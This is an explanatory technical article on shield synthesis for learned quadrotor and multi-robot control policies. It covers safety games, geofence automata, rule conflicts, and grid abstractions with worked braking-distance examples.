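# Shielding learned policies of quadrotors and multi-robot teams

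## What a shield does for a learned flight policy

A quadrotor is a small aircraft that steers by changing how fast each of its four rotors spins. Engineers used to write all of its control software by hand, but many now train part of it. A neural network tries out actions, mostly in simulation, and training reinforces the ones that score well. The result is a learned policy, a controller that chooses actions from observations. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes one that beat three human world champions at a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, reaching speeds of up to 100 km/h. The same system came only third in the race with four drones in the air at once, because it had no means of avoiding collisions.

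A shield is a program that runs alongside a learned policy. The policy flies the drone, and the shield blocks or replaces any action after which a safety violation could no longer be prevented. Engineers compute the shield in advance from a safety specification, which is a rule that something bad must never happen, and a simplified model of the drone and its surroundings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to learned controllers, drawing on earlier work on reactive systems, which are programs that respond continually to inputs. With several robots, the safe choice for one depends on what the others do, but shields for teams build on the construction for a single drone.

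### Why penalising crashes does not prevent them

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, so the policy learns which actions are bad only by taking them. At each time step, the policy observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action. The surroundings then move to a new state and return a numerical reward. This process is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which lists the states and actions and gives the probabilities of the next state for every state-action pair. Training adjusts the policy to raise its expected return. The return is the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

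A policy trained with a crash penalty has to crash, probably many times, before it can learn from the penalty. *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza, 2022), for example, set a penalty of 500 that applied once the simulated drone had hit the ground. Crashes in a simulator do no damage, so this is a problem only when training continues on a real vehicle.

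The other objection also applies in a simulator. Training maximises average reward, so a policy can score well despite rare crashes. With a penalty of 500, a shortcut worth one extra point of reward raises the average as long as it causes a crash less than once in 500 tries (ignoring the reward that the crash cuts off). A larger penalty lowers this threshold but never to zero, and it can make the policy worse. In a small grid world that Alshiekh and colleagues tested, the agent with a large penalty and no shield never reached the score that the other agents reached.

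Penalising crashes helps. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that an unshielded agent in a simulated two-drone delivery task eventually learned to avoid collisions, after many of them. But in experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, a simulated car that was penalised for each crash was still hitting walls when training ended, while the shielded car never hit one. Bahnam and colleagues also penalised crashes. They flew each of their six competition networks 100 times in a simulator that varied the drone's physical properties by up to 30%, and about 90% of the flights succeeded. Taking risks can pay off in a race, so this figure doesn't predict how a delivery drone would perform, but it shows that an excellent policy can still be far from safe.

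### Where in the control stack a shield acts

Quadrotors are controlled in layers, each turning a slow, general command into a faster, more specific one. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* shows these layers in a widely used open-source autopilot. A planner supplies a waypoint. The position controller turns the distance to it into a desired velocity, and the velocity controller turns the velocity error into a desired acceleration, which the autopilot converts into a total thrust and an attitude (the body's tilt and heading). The attitude controller then computes the desired body rates (the speeds of rotation about the drone's three axes), and the rate controller computes the torques to produce them. Finally, an allocation step divides the thrust and torque among the motors.

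A learned policy can take over at any of these layers, and the choice strongly affects how well it flies. Kaufmann and colleagues trained policies that output velocities, total thrust and body rates, or the thrust of each rotor, then tested them all in a more realistic simulator with a delay of 20 milliseconds. The rotor-level policies crashed on the fast trajectories. The other two kinds completed every trajectory, but on the fastest one the thrust-and-rate policies strayed from the track by 15 cm on average and the velocity policies by 177 cm.

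Automaton shields, which the construction below produces, usually act on waypoints or velocities because the construction needs a finite list of states, and a detailed model of a quadrotor has too many. The simulator of Kaufmann and colleagues describes a quadrotor with 17 numbers. Dividing the range of each into just ten intervals gives 10¹⁷ states, whereas Könighofer and colleagues estimate that current shielding methods can handle billions. A map of grid cells with a few speeds may need only thousands. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) therefore used grid cells with a real Crazyflie, a palm-sized research quadrotor. Its filter checked moves between cells and passed the centre of the chosen cell to the low-level controller as a waypoint.

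A shield that reasons about cells has to assume that the layers below it bring the drone to the next cell on time. Some policies also never produce a waypoint for the shield to check. According to *SkyDreamer* (2025), most racing systems output thrust and body rates. The network of Bahnam and colleagues sends motor commands 500 times a second. A safety filter, which changes a continuous command only as much as safety requires, suits these policies better.

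### From a rule to a machine

A toy problem can show the whole construction. A drone flies along a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5, at a speed of 0, 1 or 2 cells per step. At each step it can brake (speed −1), hold its speed or accelerate (speed +1), as long as its speed stays between 0 and 2. It then advances by its new speed. It must not fly past cell 5. A state consists of a cell and a speed, so there are 18 states.

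Engineers first write the rule in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary "and", "or" and "not" with operators about time. X p means that p holds at the next step, G p that it holds at every step from now on, F p that it holds at some step, and p U q that p holds until q does. The corridor rule is G inside. Rules can also have memory. Alshiekh and colleagues use a water tank whose valve, once someone closes it, must stay closed for three seconds in all:

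G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

Shields handle safety specifications, which are rules for which every violating sequence has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. "Reach the target within 30 minutes" is a safety specification, because once the deadline has been missed, nothing the drone does later can satisfy the rule. "Reach the target eventually" is not, because a drone that has not yet arrived might still do so. In a two-state example from So and colleagues, the system can step to its goal at any time, so a policy that stays put forever never makes the goal unreachable. A filter that only keeps the goal reachable therefore never intervenes, and the system never arrives. Putting a deadline on the goal fixes this problem.

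A standard translation turns the formula into a safety automaton, a finite machine that reads what happens at each step and reaches a bad state exactly when the rule is broken. The corridor rule needs one good state and one bad state. The valve rule needs more states to track how long ago the valve last moved.

The abstraction comes next, and is a finite model that covers every behaviour relevant to the rule. Here it consists of the 18 states and the arithmetic of braking and advancing. It can omit details that don't affect safety, such as the address on the parcel, but it must include everything the real drone might do that affects safety.

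Each state in the product of the two machines pairs a state of the automaton with a state of the abstraction, and each step moves both. For the corridor, the product has the original 18 states plus a single "rule broken" state. For the water tank, it has 602 states.

The product becomes a safety game between two players. One picks the drone's actions, and the other, the environment, picks among the outcomes that the abstraction allows, such as a gust or another aircraft's move. The drone's player wins if the game never reaches a bad state. Because the game treats the environment as an opponent, a winning strategy must work for every outcome in the model, however unlikely.

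To solve the game, an algorithm works backwards from failure. Let D₀ be the set of states in which the rule is broken. Then repeat:

Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ together with every state in which, for each available action, some response of the environment leads into Dₖ.

The algorithm stops when a pass adds no states. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the drone can keep the rule forever. The running time grows linearly with the size of the game, but the game can be enormous.

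The environment has no choices in the corridor, so the passes are easy to do by hand. At (cell 5, speed 2), the drone can hold its speed, which takes it to cell 7, or brake to speed 1, which takes it to cell 6. Both break the rule, so the state is losing. Every other state has at least one action that keeps the rule. At (cell 4, speed 2), for instance, the drone can brake to reach (cell 5, speed 1), then brake again to stop there. The second pass finds no state whose every action leads out of the corridor or to (cell 5, speed 2), so the remaining seventeen states are winning.

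That single losing state still changes what the drone may do two cells earlier. At (cell 3, speed 2), holding speed brings it to cell 5, which is permitted airspace. A plain check on the next position would wave the action through. But the drone would arrive at speed 2, one step from a violation that nothing could then prevent, so the shield must forbid holding and leave only braking. Accelerating at (cell 3, speed 1) leads into the same trap. These are the actions that survive:

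| Cell | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | hold, accelerate | brake, hold, accelerate | brake, hold |
| 3 | hold, accelerate | brake, hold | brake |
| 4 | hold, accelerate | brake, hold | brake |
| 5 | hold | brake | none (losing) |

The 17 winning states have 40 available actions in total, and the shield forbids 7. Five would leave the corridor at once, and a simple boundary check would catch them. The other two stay inside at first but can lead to a state where a later exit can't be ruled out, and finding them requires solving a game.

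With a top speed of 3, the first pass removes (5, 2), (4, 3) and (5, 3), where each pair gives the drone's cell and speed. The second pass removes (3, 3), because even the hardest braking from there leads to (5, 2). In general, stopping from speed v takes v(v − 1)/2 further cells, and a state is winning exactly when at least that many cells remain ahead. For one drone in a corridor, the algorithm therefore gives the same answer as the braking-distance formula. It is useful for problems that have no known formula. Könighofer and colleagues work through a grid in which a southwest wind can turn a northward or eastward move into a diagonal one. One cell beside a building is losing because the wind can push the drone into the wall whether it moves north or east. Further passes find cells from which the wind can force a crash in two or three steps.

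The last stage builds a machine that tracks the current state of the product and permits an action only if every possible successor lies in the winning region. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield built this way is as permissive as the abstraction allows. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, that action could lead to a violation that no later choice would avert. A vaguer abstraction is consistent with more such environments, so its shield blocks more actions.

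### Pre-shielding and post-shielding

A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. Pre-shielding, also known as action masking, gives the policy only the safe actions to choose from. At (cell 3, speed 2), the only safe action is "brake". Post-shielding lets the policy choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe, so if the policy outputs "hold" in that state, the drone receives "brake". Each time the shield blocks or replaces an action, that counts as an intervention.

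Pre-shielding leaves the final decision with the policy, but it needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Several common algorithms have versions that do. Post-shielding works with any policy, even one that can't be retrained, but it needs a rule for choosing the substitute action. If the policy selects acceleration at (cell 3, speed 1), for example, both braking and holding are safe, and the game does not rank them. The basic construction of Alshiekh and colleagues fixes an arbitrary safe action in advance. They also describe a variant in which the policy submits a ranked list and the shield takes the first safe entry. For continuous actions, the shield can substitute the nearest safe action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a separate method called action projection.

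The heavy computation happens before the flight. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a Python library that calculates the risk of every action in every state of the model once and stores the results. During training or flight, the library translates each observation into a state of the model and looks up which actions fall within the permitted risk. The shield has to stay on after training because its interventions also shape what the policy learns, and a policy that has always flown with a shield may never have learned to brake by itself.

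### What the guarantee says

The drone never breaks the rule if it starts in the winning region, the abstraction allows everything it does in reality, the shield always reads the drone's true state, and every command passes through the shield. This follows by induction, because each winning state has at least one permitted action, and each permitted action leads to another winning state whatever the environment does. The argument doesn't depend on the policy, so the guarantee holds even if the policy is untrained, badly trained or hostile.

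The guarantee is only as good as those four assumptions, and the corridor shows how each can fail.

A shield can fail if its model omits something the real drone can do. At (cell 3, speed 2), for example, the shield sends "brake", but a weak battery or a tailwind keeps the speed at 2, so the drone reaches (cell 5, speed 2) and overshoots on the next step. The model need not be exact. Krasowski and colleagues require it to be conformant, meaning that it covers at least everything the real system can do; extra behaviour makes the shield more restrictive but no less safe. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, an observation that contradicts the abstraction moves the game to a "paradise state", which counts as won from then on. This makes sense mathematically, since the shield only has to guarantee correct behaviour in environments that fit the model. In flight, however, it means that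 the shield permits every action just after an observation has shown its model to be wrong. Anyone who builds such a shield should detect that state and attach an emergency action to it.

A shield with a perfect model can still fail if the sensing is wrong. If the drone is in cell 3 at speed 2 but its reported position is cell 2, the shield permits "hold", and the drone is lost one step later. Könighofer and colleagues likewise note that a shield can keep the system out of any state labelled "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. A mistake in the function that translates observations into model states, which the user writes in Pranger and Könighofer's library, has the same effect as a bad sensor.

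The starting state matters because no action is safe outside the winning region. This is the situation if a pilot hands over control at (cell 5, speed 2). Könighofer and colleagues recommend preparing a fallback, such as braking, landing or allowing only the least risky action. A fallback is sensible, but it does not restore the shield's guarantee.

Bypassing is the easiest of the four to overlook on a real autopilot. As PX4's *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)* explains, an external computer may send commands at any layer, from positions down to individual motors, and the autopilot then disables the controllers that those commands skip. A shield that checks only velocity commands won't catch a policy whose software starts sending body rates. The autopilot can also overrule the shield. If messages from the external computer arrive less than twice a second, the autopilot takes back control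 after a timeout and, depending on its settings, lands the drone, returns it to its launch point or performs another failsafe action. A return flight may well cross a cell that the shield had kept closed, so failsafe manoeuvres need the same check against the rule as the drone's other actions.

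## Writing geofences and airspace limits as automata

A geofence is a boundary in space, and sometimes in time, that an aircraft must not cross. To write one as a safety specification, an engineer first labels the cells of the map. For example, "inside" might mark the permitted volume, "school" the cells above a school, and "high" the cells above the legal ceiling. Other labels come from events in flight, such as "low" for a battery warning. The temporal logic formula and its safety automaton then refer to these labels.

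### Rules without memory

The simplest airspace rules are a keep-in volume (G inside), a keep-out zone (G ¬school), and an altitude ceiling (G ¬high). Like the corridor rule, each needs only two automaton states. All three combined also need only two, because a single forbidden label breaks the combined rule regardless of which labels came before.

European rules for low-risk flights set the altitude ceiling at 120 metres, and US rules for small drones set it at 400 feet. Both are measured from the ground below, so whether a cell is labelled "high" depends on the terrain under it. With the method in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024), the engineer can write the numbers into the formula, for example G(altitude ≤ ground + 120). The method replaces each comparison with a true-or-false variable and adds a formula recording which combinations can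 occur. For example, no altitude is both below 100 metres and above 120. Ordinary shield synthesis can then construct the shield automatically from the resulting rules.

### Rules with memory

A zone that closes and reopens needs an automaton whose state records whether the zone is closed. The corresponding formula uses the "weak until" operator, where p W q means that p holds until q does, or forever if q never does.

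G((notice ∧ ¬reopen) → X(¬zone W reopen))

In words, from the step after a closure notice, the drone must stay out of the zone until it reopens. The low-battery rule is similar. Let "stray" be true whenever the drone enters a zone that is not on its route home:

G(low → X G ¬stray)

Each rule needs three states:

| Rule | Current state | What happens in the step | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed closure | Open | notice without reopening | Closed |
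| | Open | anything else | Open |
| | Closed | reopening | Open |
| | Closed | no reopening, drone outside the zone | Closed |
| | Closed | no reopening, drone in the zone | Broken |
| Low battery | Normal | battery warning | Low |
| | Normal | no warning | Normal |
| | Low | drone enters a zone off the route | Broken |
| | Low | anything else | Low |

The X after each arrow is easy to leave out, but without it the shield is too restrictive. In the safety game of the previous section, the drone moves and then the environment responds, so a closure notice can arrive just as the drone enters the zone. Without the X, this would break the rule immediately, so every cell of the zone would be losing and the shield would keep the drone out even when the zone was open. Without its X, the battery rule would likewise confine the drone to its route home from the moment it took off.

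With one X, the drone may use the parts of the zone that it can leave in one step. More X's give more warning but require extra states to count the steps. If closures follow a published timetable, the engineer can instead add a clock to the model, which lets the shield determine when the drone has to start leaving.

Memory makes the game larger. Rules without memory only mark some cells as bad, but the closure automaton has two working states, so the product needs two copies of the map. Ten zones that close independently need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies, and the battery rule doubles that. The battery rule above keeps the drone out of other zones but doesn't make it go home, so it could hover until the battery died. Requiring it to land by a deadline adds more states. In a case study in *Shield synthesis* (Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017), the automaton for a map of connected waypoints had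 16 states. Adding a rule that a drone with a low battery must reach its landing site within 10 steps raised this to 115.

### When the rules conflict

Rules that are sensible individually can be impossible to follow together. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Singapore's driving handbooks. One item advises leaving a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle, and another prohibits crossing a double white line. On a narrow road with such a line, a car can't pass a badly parked vehicle without breaking one of these rules.

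Drone rules can conflict in less obvious ways, even when each is easy to follow on its own. Suppose that home, a school yard and a depot lie in a row, one step apart. The yard follows the closure rule above, and a drone with a low battery must be home within three steps. If the yard closes just as the drone reaches the depot, and the battery warning then comes on, the drone breaks the battery rule if it stays and the closure rule if it flies home.

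No shield can protect a mission that starts in that position. If the mission starts at home, synthesis succeeds, because the drone can keep both rules by never flying to the depot. The resulting shield is correct but blocks every delivery. An engineer who only checks whether synthesis succeeded will miss this, but can catch it by also checking that the drone can reach the places it has to visit without leaving the winning region.

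Könighofer and colleagues describe tools for finding the cause. When the starting state lies outside the winning region, the environment has a counterstrategy, a way of responding to the drone's moves that always ends in a violation, and the same game-solving methods can compute it. For a single blocked action, their tool looks for an unsafe core, a set of rules that together make the action unsafe, none of which can be dropped. For the flight to the depot, the core contains both rules, so relaxing either one might help.

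A counterstrategy can be too large to read, so the tool also looks for a countertrace, a fixed sequence of events that forces the drone to break a rule whatever it does. In this example, the countertrace would be a closure notice on arrival, then a battery warning, and no reopening. Some conflicts have no countertrace, and searching for one can be slow. Finding the cores also takes a lot of computation, since in that study it meant computing a shield for every subset of the rules.

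The diagnosis doesn't determine which rule to relax. The engineer could approve the depot as an emergency landing site or exempt a drone with a low battery from the closure, though the exemption may need permission from whoever closed the yard.

### Shields between an operator and an aircraft

Shields were used in hardware design before they were applied to drones. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) attached them to circuits that were too complex to verify. The shields corrected a circuit's outputs, and the main difficulty was returning control to the circuit afterwards.

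Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with traffic lights at a crossing. The two roads must never have green together, and both must have red before green switches from one road to the other. A faulty controller gives green to both roads, then to the first road only. If the shield corrects the fault by giving green only to the second road, it must show red to both at the next step, overruling the controller twice. If it shows red to both immediately, it can follow the controller from the next step on.

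A k-stabilizing shield overrules the controller for at most k consecutive steps after each wrong output. An output is wrong if the environment could force a violation after it. In the 2015 version, a second wrong output during the recovery puts the shield into a fail-safe mode. In this mode, it still enforces the rules but no longer minimizes its corrections.

For drones, there may be no such k, because a single correction can leave the aircraft out of step with its planner forever. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019; first presented in 2016) describes a shield placed between an unmanned aircraft's autopilot and the operator and planning software that sent it waypoints. The map had 15 waypoints, and one of the six rules required the aircraft to leave a restricted zone within two steps. In one example, the operator orders the aircraft to wait at waypoint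 12, inside that zone. When the two-step limit is reached, the shield sends the aircraft to waypoint 15. The planner still has the aircraft at 12 and orders it to 13, which has no direct connection to 15, so the shield has to route it through 14. Before the aircraft catches up, the operator changes the plan, and the shield must deviate again.

An admissible shield has no fixed limit on the number of steps recovery can take. When it can guarantee recovery, it recovers in the fewest steps it can guarantee. When it can't, it chooses the correction that would end soonest if the operator's next commands happened to help. For instance, if the planner places the aircraft at 13 when it is really at 14, an order to wait at 13 lets it catch up. The shield can also recover from errors made during a recovery. The aircraft always follows the rules, but an uncooperative operator could prevent the shield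 from ever handing back control.

This flexibility took a lot of computing, because the shield has to track every state that the planner might have intended. The number of possibilities can grow exponentially with the number of automaton states. Humphrey and colleagues needed 12 seconds to build a shield for the waypoint connections alone and 690 seconds once they added the ten-step battery deadline. They timed no combination of more than four of the six rules.

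In 2017 Könighofer and colleagues used the same map but placed the shield before the operator, who could choose only from a list of safe waypoints. This is pre-shielding applied to a person. It removes the need to infer what the operator intended, and the combination that had taken 690 seconds took 1.6 seconds, though on a faster computer. In a flight simulator, once the aircraft had spent two steps in the restricted zone, the display disabled the waypoints inside it and showed the reason.

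A learned policy that observes the drone's true position at every step doesn't have this problem, because it bases each action on that position. The problem occurs when a planner sends a list of waypoints and assumes that the drone has followed them. In that case, the simplest remedy is to report each correction back to the planner.

### Boundaries that change in flight

The shields above work only if the engineer knows every possible rule in advance and can fit them all into one game. With hundreds of zones that might close, the game needs too many copies of the map. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) does part of the computation before flight and the rest during it. The engineer supplies a list of basic rules, each of the form "always stay in this set of safe states", and any combination of them may apply at a given moment.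 A list of n rules gives 2ⁿ combinations, but the method computes only n shields beforehand, one per rule.

When the active rules change, the software first intersects the shields for those rules, keeping only the actions that all of them permit. This can leave dead ends, states with no permitted action, such as where a drone can avoid one zone only by turning left and another only by turning right. The software removes these states, along with any action that might lead to them, and repeats until no dead ends remain. Corsi and colleagues prove that the resulting shield is as permissive as one computed from scratch on the same abstraction. It is quicker to compute because the basic shields have already discarded many unsafe actions.

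In a simulated test of the method, a ground robot discovered stationary obstacles as it moved. Each grid cell in its field of view could hold an obstacle, so even the coarsest grid gave 400 possible positions and 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations. The preparation took about 3 minutes on that grid and 19 on the finest. Updates during the run averaged between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, and were up to five times faster than recomputing the shield. The robot never hit anything, but it sometimes got stuck.

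Those update times would suit a geofence that changes every few minutes, but not one that changes at every control step, because the robot's model advanced in steps of 0.1 seconds. A drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 20 metres during a two-second update.

To switch shields safely, the robot treats everything beyond its view as an obstacle and keeps the old shield until the new one has a safe action for its current state. The safety proof relies on obstacles being stationary, so that free space stays free. An airspace closure violates this assumption because it can forbid the cell the drone is in. Using the method for closures would therefore require enough warning to update the shield and fly out of the zone.

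### Geofences in flight software

The geofence in an ordinary autopilot is much simpler. In PX4, the operator draws areas that the drone must stay inside or outside and can set a maximum height and distance from home. If the drone crosses a boundary, the autopilot takes a preset action, such as warning the pilot, hovering, returning or landing. The operator can also set it to act when it predicts a crossing. The geofence takes minutes to set up and needs no model of the mission. But the autopilot doesn't check in advance whether its response will break other rules, and nothing warns the operator when rules conflict.

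Many geofences also leave the decision to the pilot. EU product rules require drones in classes C1 to C3 to have "geo-awareness", a function that loads airspace limits and warns the pilot of a possible breach, but the rules don't require the drone to stop by itself. The manufacturer DJI used to block flights in its own no-fly zones in the United States, but in January 2025 it replaced the blocks with warnings that the pilot can dismiss.

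A warning on a pilot's screen has no effect on a learned policy, so an autonomous drone's shield has to receive the airspace data as labels, and someone has to keep that data up to date. The autopilot's own fence is still a useful backup in case the shield fails. It should sit slightly outside the shield's boundary so that permitted flight near the edge doesn't trigger it.

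## Building a finite model of a quadrotor

The corridor drone had 18 states. A standard quadrotor model describes each state with 12 numbers, three each for position, velocity, attitude and rate of rotation. Kaufmann and colleagues used 17. Even with 12, dividing each variable's range into ten intervals gives 10¹² cells, one for every combination of intervals. Recording which of 32 actions are safe in a cell takes four bytes, so the finished shield would fill 4 terabytes. It would also be too coarse to be useful, because ten intervals across a 200-metre site make cells 20 metres wide.

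A finite model of position and velocity alone is manageable. Dividing each of those six variables into 20 intervals gives 6.4 × 10⁷ cells, which take up 256 megabytes. Practical abstractions therefore tend to leave out attitude and rotation. But a quadrotor accelerates sideways by tilting, and tilting takes time, so the missing variables affect where the drone goes. The model has to account for them with an allowance for error.

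### A simple model above a tracking controller

The usual remedy has two layers. The upper layer uses a simple model of the quadrotor, such as a point with a position and a velocity, that moves through the airspace. In the lower layer, a tracking controller that uses the full state makes the quadrotor follow the point. An offline computation bounds how far the quadrotor can stray from the point. The engineer enlarges every forbidden region by that bound and builds the shield for the point. The learned policy steers the point, and the shield checks the policy's actions.

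*FaSTrack* (2017) computed such a bound for a 10-variable quadrotor following a point. The method finds the largest separation that the worst-case point motion and wind could cause despite the controller. The bound was 0.81 m along each axis, so a 3-metre gap between two buildings is only 1.38 m wide for the point. The bound is large partly because the point has no inertia and can stop instantly, so the bound must include the quadrotor's braking distance. Giving the point its own velocity moves the braking into the upper model but adds three variables to grid.

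The tracking error bound holds only for the controller used to compute it, so anyone who replaces that controller with a neural network needs a new bound. In a five-variable example in *FaSTrack* (2021), an ordinary controller ran while the error was small, and the optimal tracking controller took over whenever the error exceeded 0.02. The error stayed well below the bound of 0.065.

The bound can be too hard to compute. *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (2018) used a seven-variable quadrotor model whose axes can't be separated, which is already too complex for exact grid methods. It approximated the solution, and a Crazyflie flying around obstacles stayed well within the resulting bound. *Technical Report: Safe, Aggressive Quadrotor Flight via Reachability-based Trajectory Design* (2019) estimated the error of a 12-variable model by sampling, which can miss the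 worst case.

A shield's margin has to cover the largest error, so a typical error is a poor basis for it. *A modified Bellman-Ford Algorithm for Application in Symbolic Optimal Control* (Kreuzer, Weber and Knoll, 2025) allows a miniature quadcopter to deviate by 0.075 m, citing a median positioning error below 0.04 m. This allowance is suitable for its use in the paper, as the threshold at which a monitor re-estimates where the drone is heading, but the median does not show how large the errors can get.

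### From continuous motion to cells

To build the abstraction, the engineer chooses the cells, a finite list of actions and a decision period. The actions might be accelerations of −4, 0 or +4 m/s² along each of the three axes, which gives 27 combinations.

For each cell and action, the software then works out where the point could be at the end of the period if it started anywhere in the cell. The exact set of these positions usually has an awkward shape, so *A generalized Bellman-Ford Algorithm for Application in Symbolic Optimal Control* (Weber, Kreuzer and Knoll, 2020) encloses it in a box and counts every cell that the box touches as a possible successor. This over-approximation may include cells that the point can't reach, but it never omits one that it can. A few unbounded cells around the grid account for any motion that leaves it.

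The remaining steps are the same safety game as in the corridor, with the possible successor cells as the environment's responses. A cell initially counts as safe only if it lies entirely in permitted airspace.

Coarse cells can cause this computation to mark safe states as unsafe. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen et al., 2024) gives an example in which a point circles an obstacle and never touches it. On a four-by-four grid, each cell contains some state that leads to a cell already marked unsafe, so the unsafe marking spreads until it covers the whole grid.

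### When the shield carries over to the vehicle

A shield for the abstraction protects the continuous system if the two are linked by a feedback refinement relation, the subject of *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (2015). *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) states it as two conditions. Let Q(x) be the cell containing state x. For every state x and every action u that the abstraction offers in Q(x):

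1. The real system can also take action u in state x.
2. Every state that the real system can reach from x under u lies in a cell that the abstraction lists as a successor of Q(x) under u.

*Barrier Function-based Distributed Symbolic Controller for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) also requires the relation to be strict, which here means that every state belongs to some cell. The shield then only needs to find the current cell and look up its actions. If the drone starts in the winning region, condition 2 keeps it there. The 2015 paper proves that every controller for the abstraction works on the real system through this lookup if and only if the relation holds.

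In the two-layer design, the point is the "real system" in these conditions. It exists only in software, so it follows its equations exactly. The tracking bound accounts for the quadrotor's deviation from the point.

Both conditions apply only at decision times. At 10 m/s, a drone with a half-second period covers 5 metres between decisions and could cross a narrow no-fly strip without being inside it when the shield checks. One fix is to enclose the whole path during the period, not just its end, and forbid any action whose enclosure touches a forbidden region. A cruder fix is to enlarge the forbidden regions by half the maximum travel distance, 2.5 metres here. This is enough because every point on the path lies within that distance of one of its ends.

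Some tools save time by sampling. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) simulates the system from a few points in each cell and records where it ends up. For a ball that a player must keep bouncing, an earlier study needed 41 hours with guaranteed reachability and 19 minutes with sampling. But sampling can miss a reachable cell, which breaks condition 2. The tool's developers therefore tested the ball's shield and found no failure in 10,000 simulated runs. With 99% confidence, the chance of failure per run is below about 0.05% for the policy they tested, but another policy might visit any missed cells more often.

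### Braking from 6 metres per second

Suppose that a drone flies straight towards a boundary at 6 m/s. It can brake or accelerate at 4 m/s² and makes a decision every 0.5 seconds, so each decision changes its speed by 2 m/s or leaves it alone. Stopping from speed v takes v²/(2 × 4) metres:

- If it brakes now, it needs 36/8 = 4.5 m.
- If it holds its speed for one period, it covers 3 m and then needs 4.5 m to stop, for a total of 7.5 m.
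- If it accelerates for one period, it covers 3.5 m and reaches 8 m/s, from which it needs another 8 m, for a total of 11.5 m.

With 7 metres left, an exact shield would permit only braking.

A grid shield needs more room because its decisions depend only on which cell the drone is in, so they must be safe even if the drone is at the front edge. The table shows how far from the boundary a drone at the rear edge of its cell must be for the shield to permit each action.

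| Action in the next half second | Exact distance | With 0.5 m cells | With 1 m cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 4.5 m | 5 m | 7 m |
| Hold speed | 7.5 m | 8 m | 10 m |
| Accelerate | 11.5 m | 12 m | 15 m |

The 0.5 m cells add exactly one cell width, while the 1 m cells add as much as 3.5 m because the error accumulates. In the first period of braking, the drone travels 2.5 m, and a 1 m cell shifted by that distance overlaps two cells. The game has to place the drone in the one nearer the boundary, and this happens again in each of the next two periods. With 0.5 m cells, every move is a whole number of cells, so the shifted cell always lines up with a single cell.

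Speed cells also make the shield more conservative. If a cell covers speeds from 6 to 7 m/s, the shield must use 7 m/s, and the exact braking distance rises to 6.1 m.

Position error and tracking error both add to these distances. If the drone may be 0.3 m closer to the boundary than the shield's data indicate, the distances with 0.5 m cells become 5.3, 8.3 and 12.3 m, provided that the cell edges line up with the enlarged forbidden region. If they don't line up, the distances also grow by part of a cell. With a sensor, the error may also change between decisions, so that the reading is 0.3 m behind the drone at one decision and 0.3 m ahead at the next. The shield may then find no safe action although the drone is still safe. It needs either a second 0.3 m of margin or a standing instruction to brake in that case.

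A shorter decision period needs smaller cells. With a period of 0.1 seconds, the drone travels only 0.6 m when it holds its speed for one period, but braking takes 15 periods instead of three, and each can add a rounding error. On 1 m cells, the abstraction allows a drone moving at 2 m/s to enter a new cell every 0.1 seconds, as if it were flying at 10 m/s.

### Making the model smaller

Rounding errors shrink if the cell edges run parallel to the motion. For the braking drone, we can replace the position x with the point where the drone would stop, s = x + v²/8. This value stays constant during braking, so on a grid of s and v the rounding happens once instead of in every period. This method requires knowing the deceleration. If the actual deceleration varies, s drifts during braking, and the abstraction must include that drift.

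Brorholt and colleagues developed this idea for shields in their 2024 paper. They map each cell back to the original coordinates, compute the motion there and map the result forward again. They prove that the resulting shield is safe for the original system. For a satellite orbiting among obstacles, changing to polar coordinates cut the grid from 176,400 cells to 27,300 and the computation from 161 seconds to 10. For the bouncing ball, they replaced height with mechanical energy, which stays constant in free fall. This cut the grid from 520,000 cells to 650 and the computation from 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds. Pairing energy with height instead of velocity made every cell losing, because energy and height don't determine whether the ball is rising or falling.

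Separating the axes can reduce the number of cells even more. A single grid covering a 200-metre cube, with 0.5 m position cells and nine speeds per axis, has about 47 billion cells, while three separate grids, one per axis, have 10,800 in total. *Automata-based Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Systems* (2021) separated the axes for a quadrotor following a ground vehicle, and the 2021 version of *FaSTrack* split its 10-variable model into parts with four, four and two variables.

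The rule must also separate by axis. A box-shaped keep-in volume does, since the drone is inside exactly when each coordinate is within its limits. A keep-out zone generally can't be split this way, because a drone may share the zone's east–west range as long as it is clear of the zone in another direction, and no single-axis shield can check that. The axes also share the rotors' thrust, so the engineer must reserve part of it for each axis.

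Grids can also be finer where precision matters. *Flexible Computational Pipelines for Robust Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (2019) modelled a lunar lander, whose tilt affects its horizontal position only by first changing its velocity. Over a short period that effect is small, so a coarse grid for tilt is enough when computing the next position.

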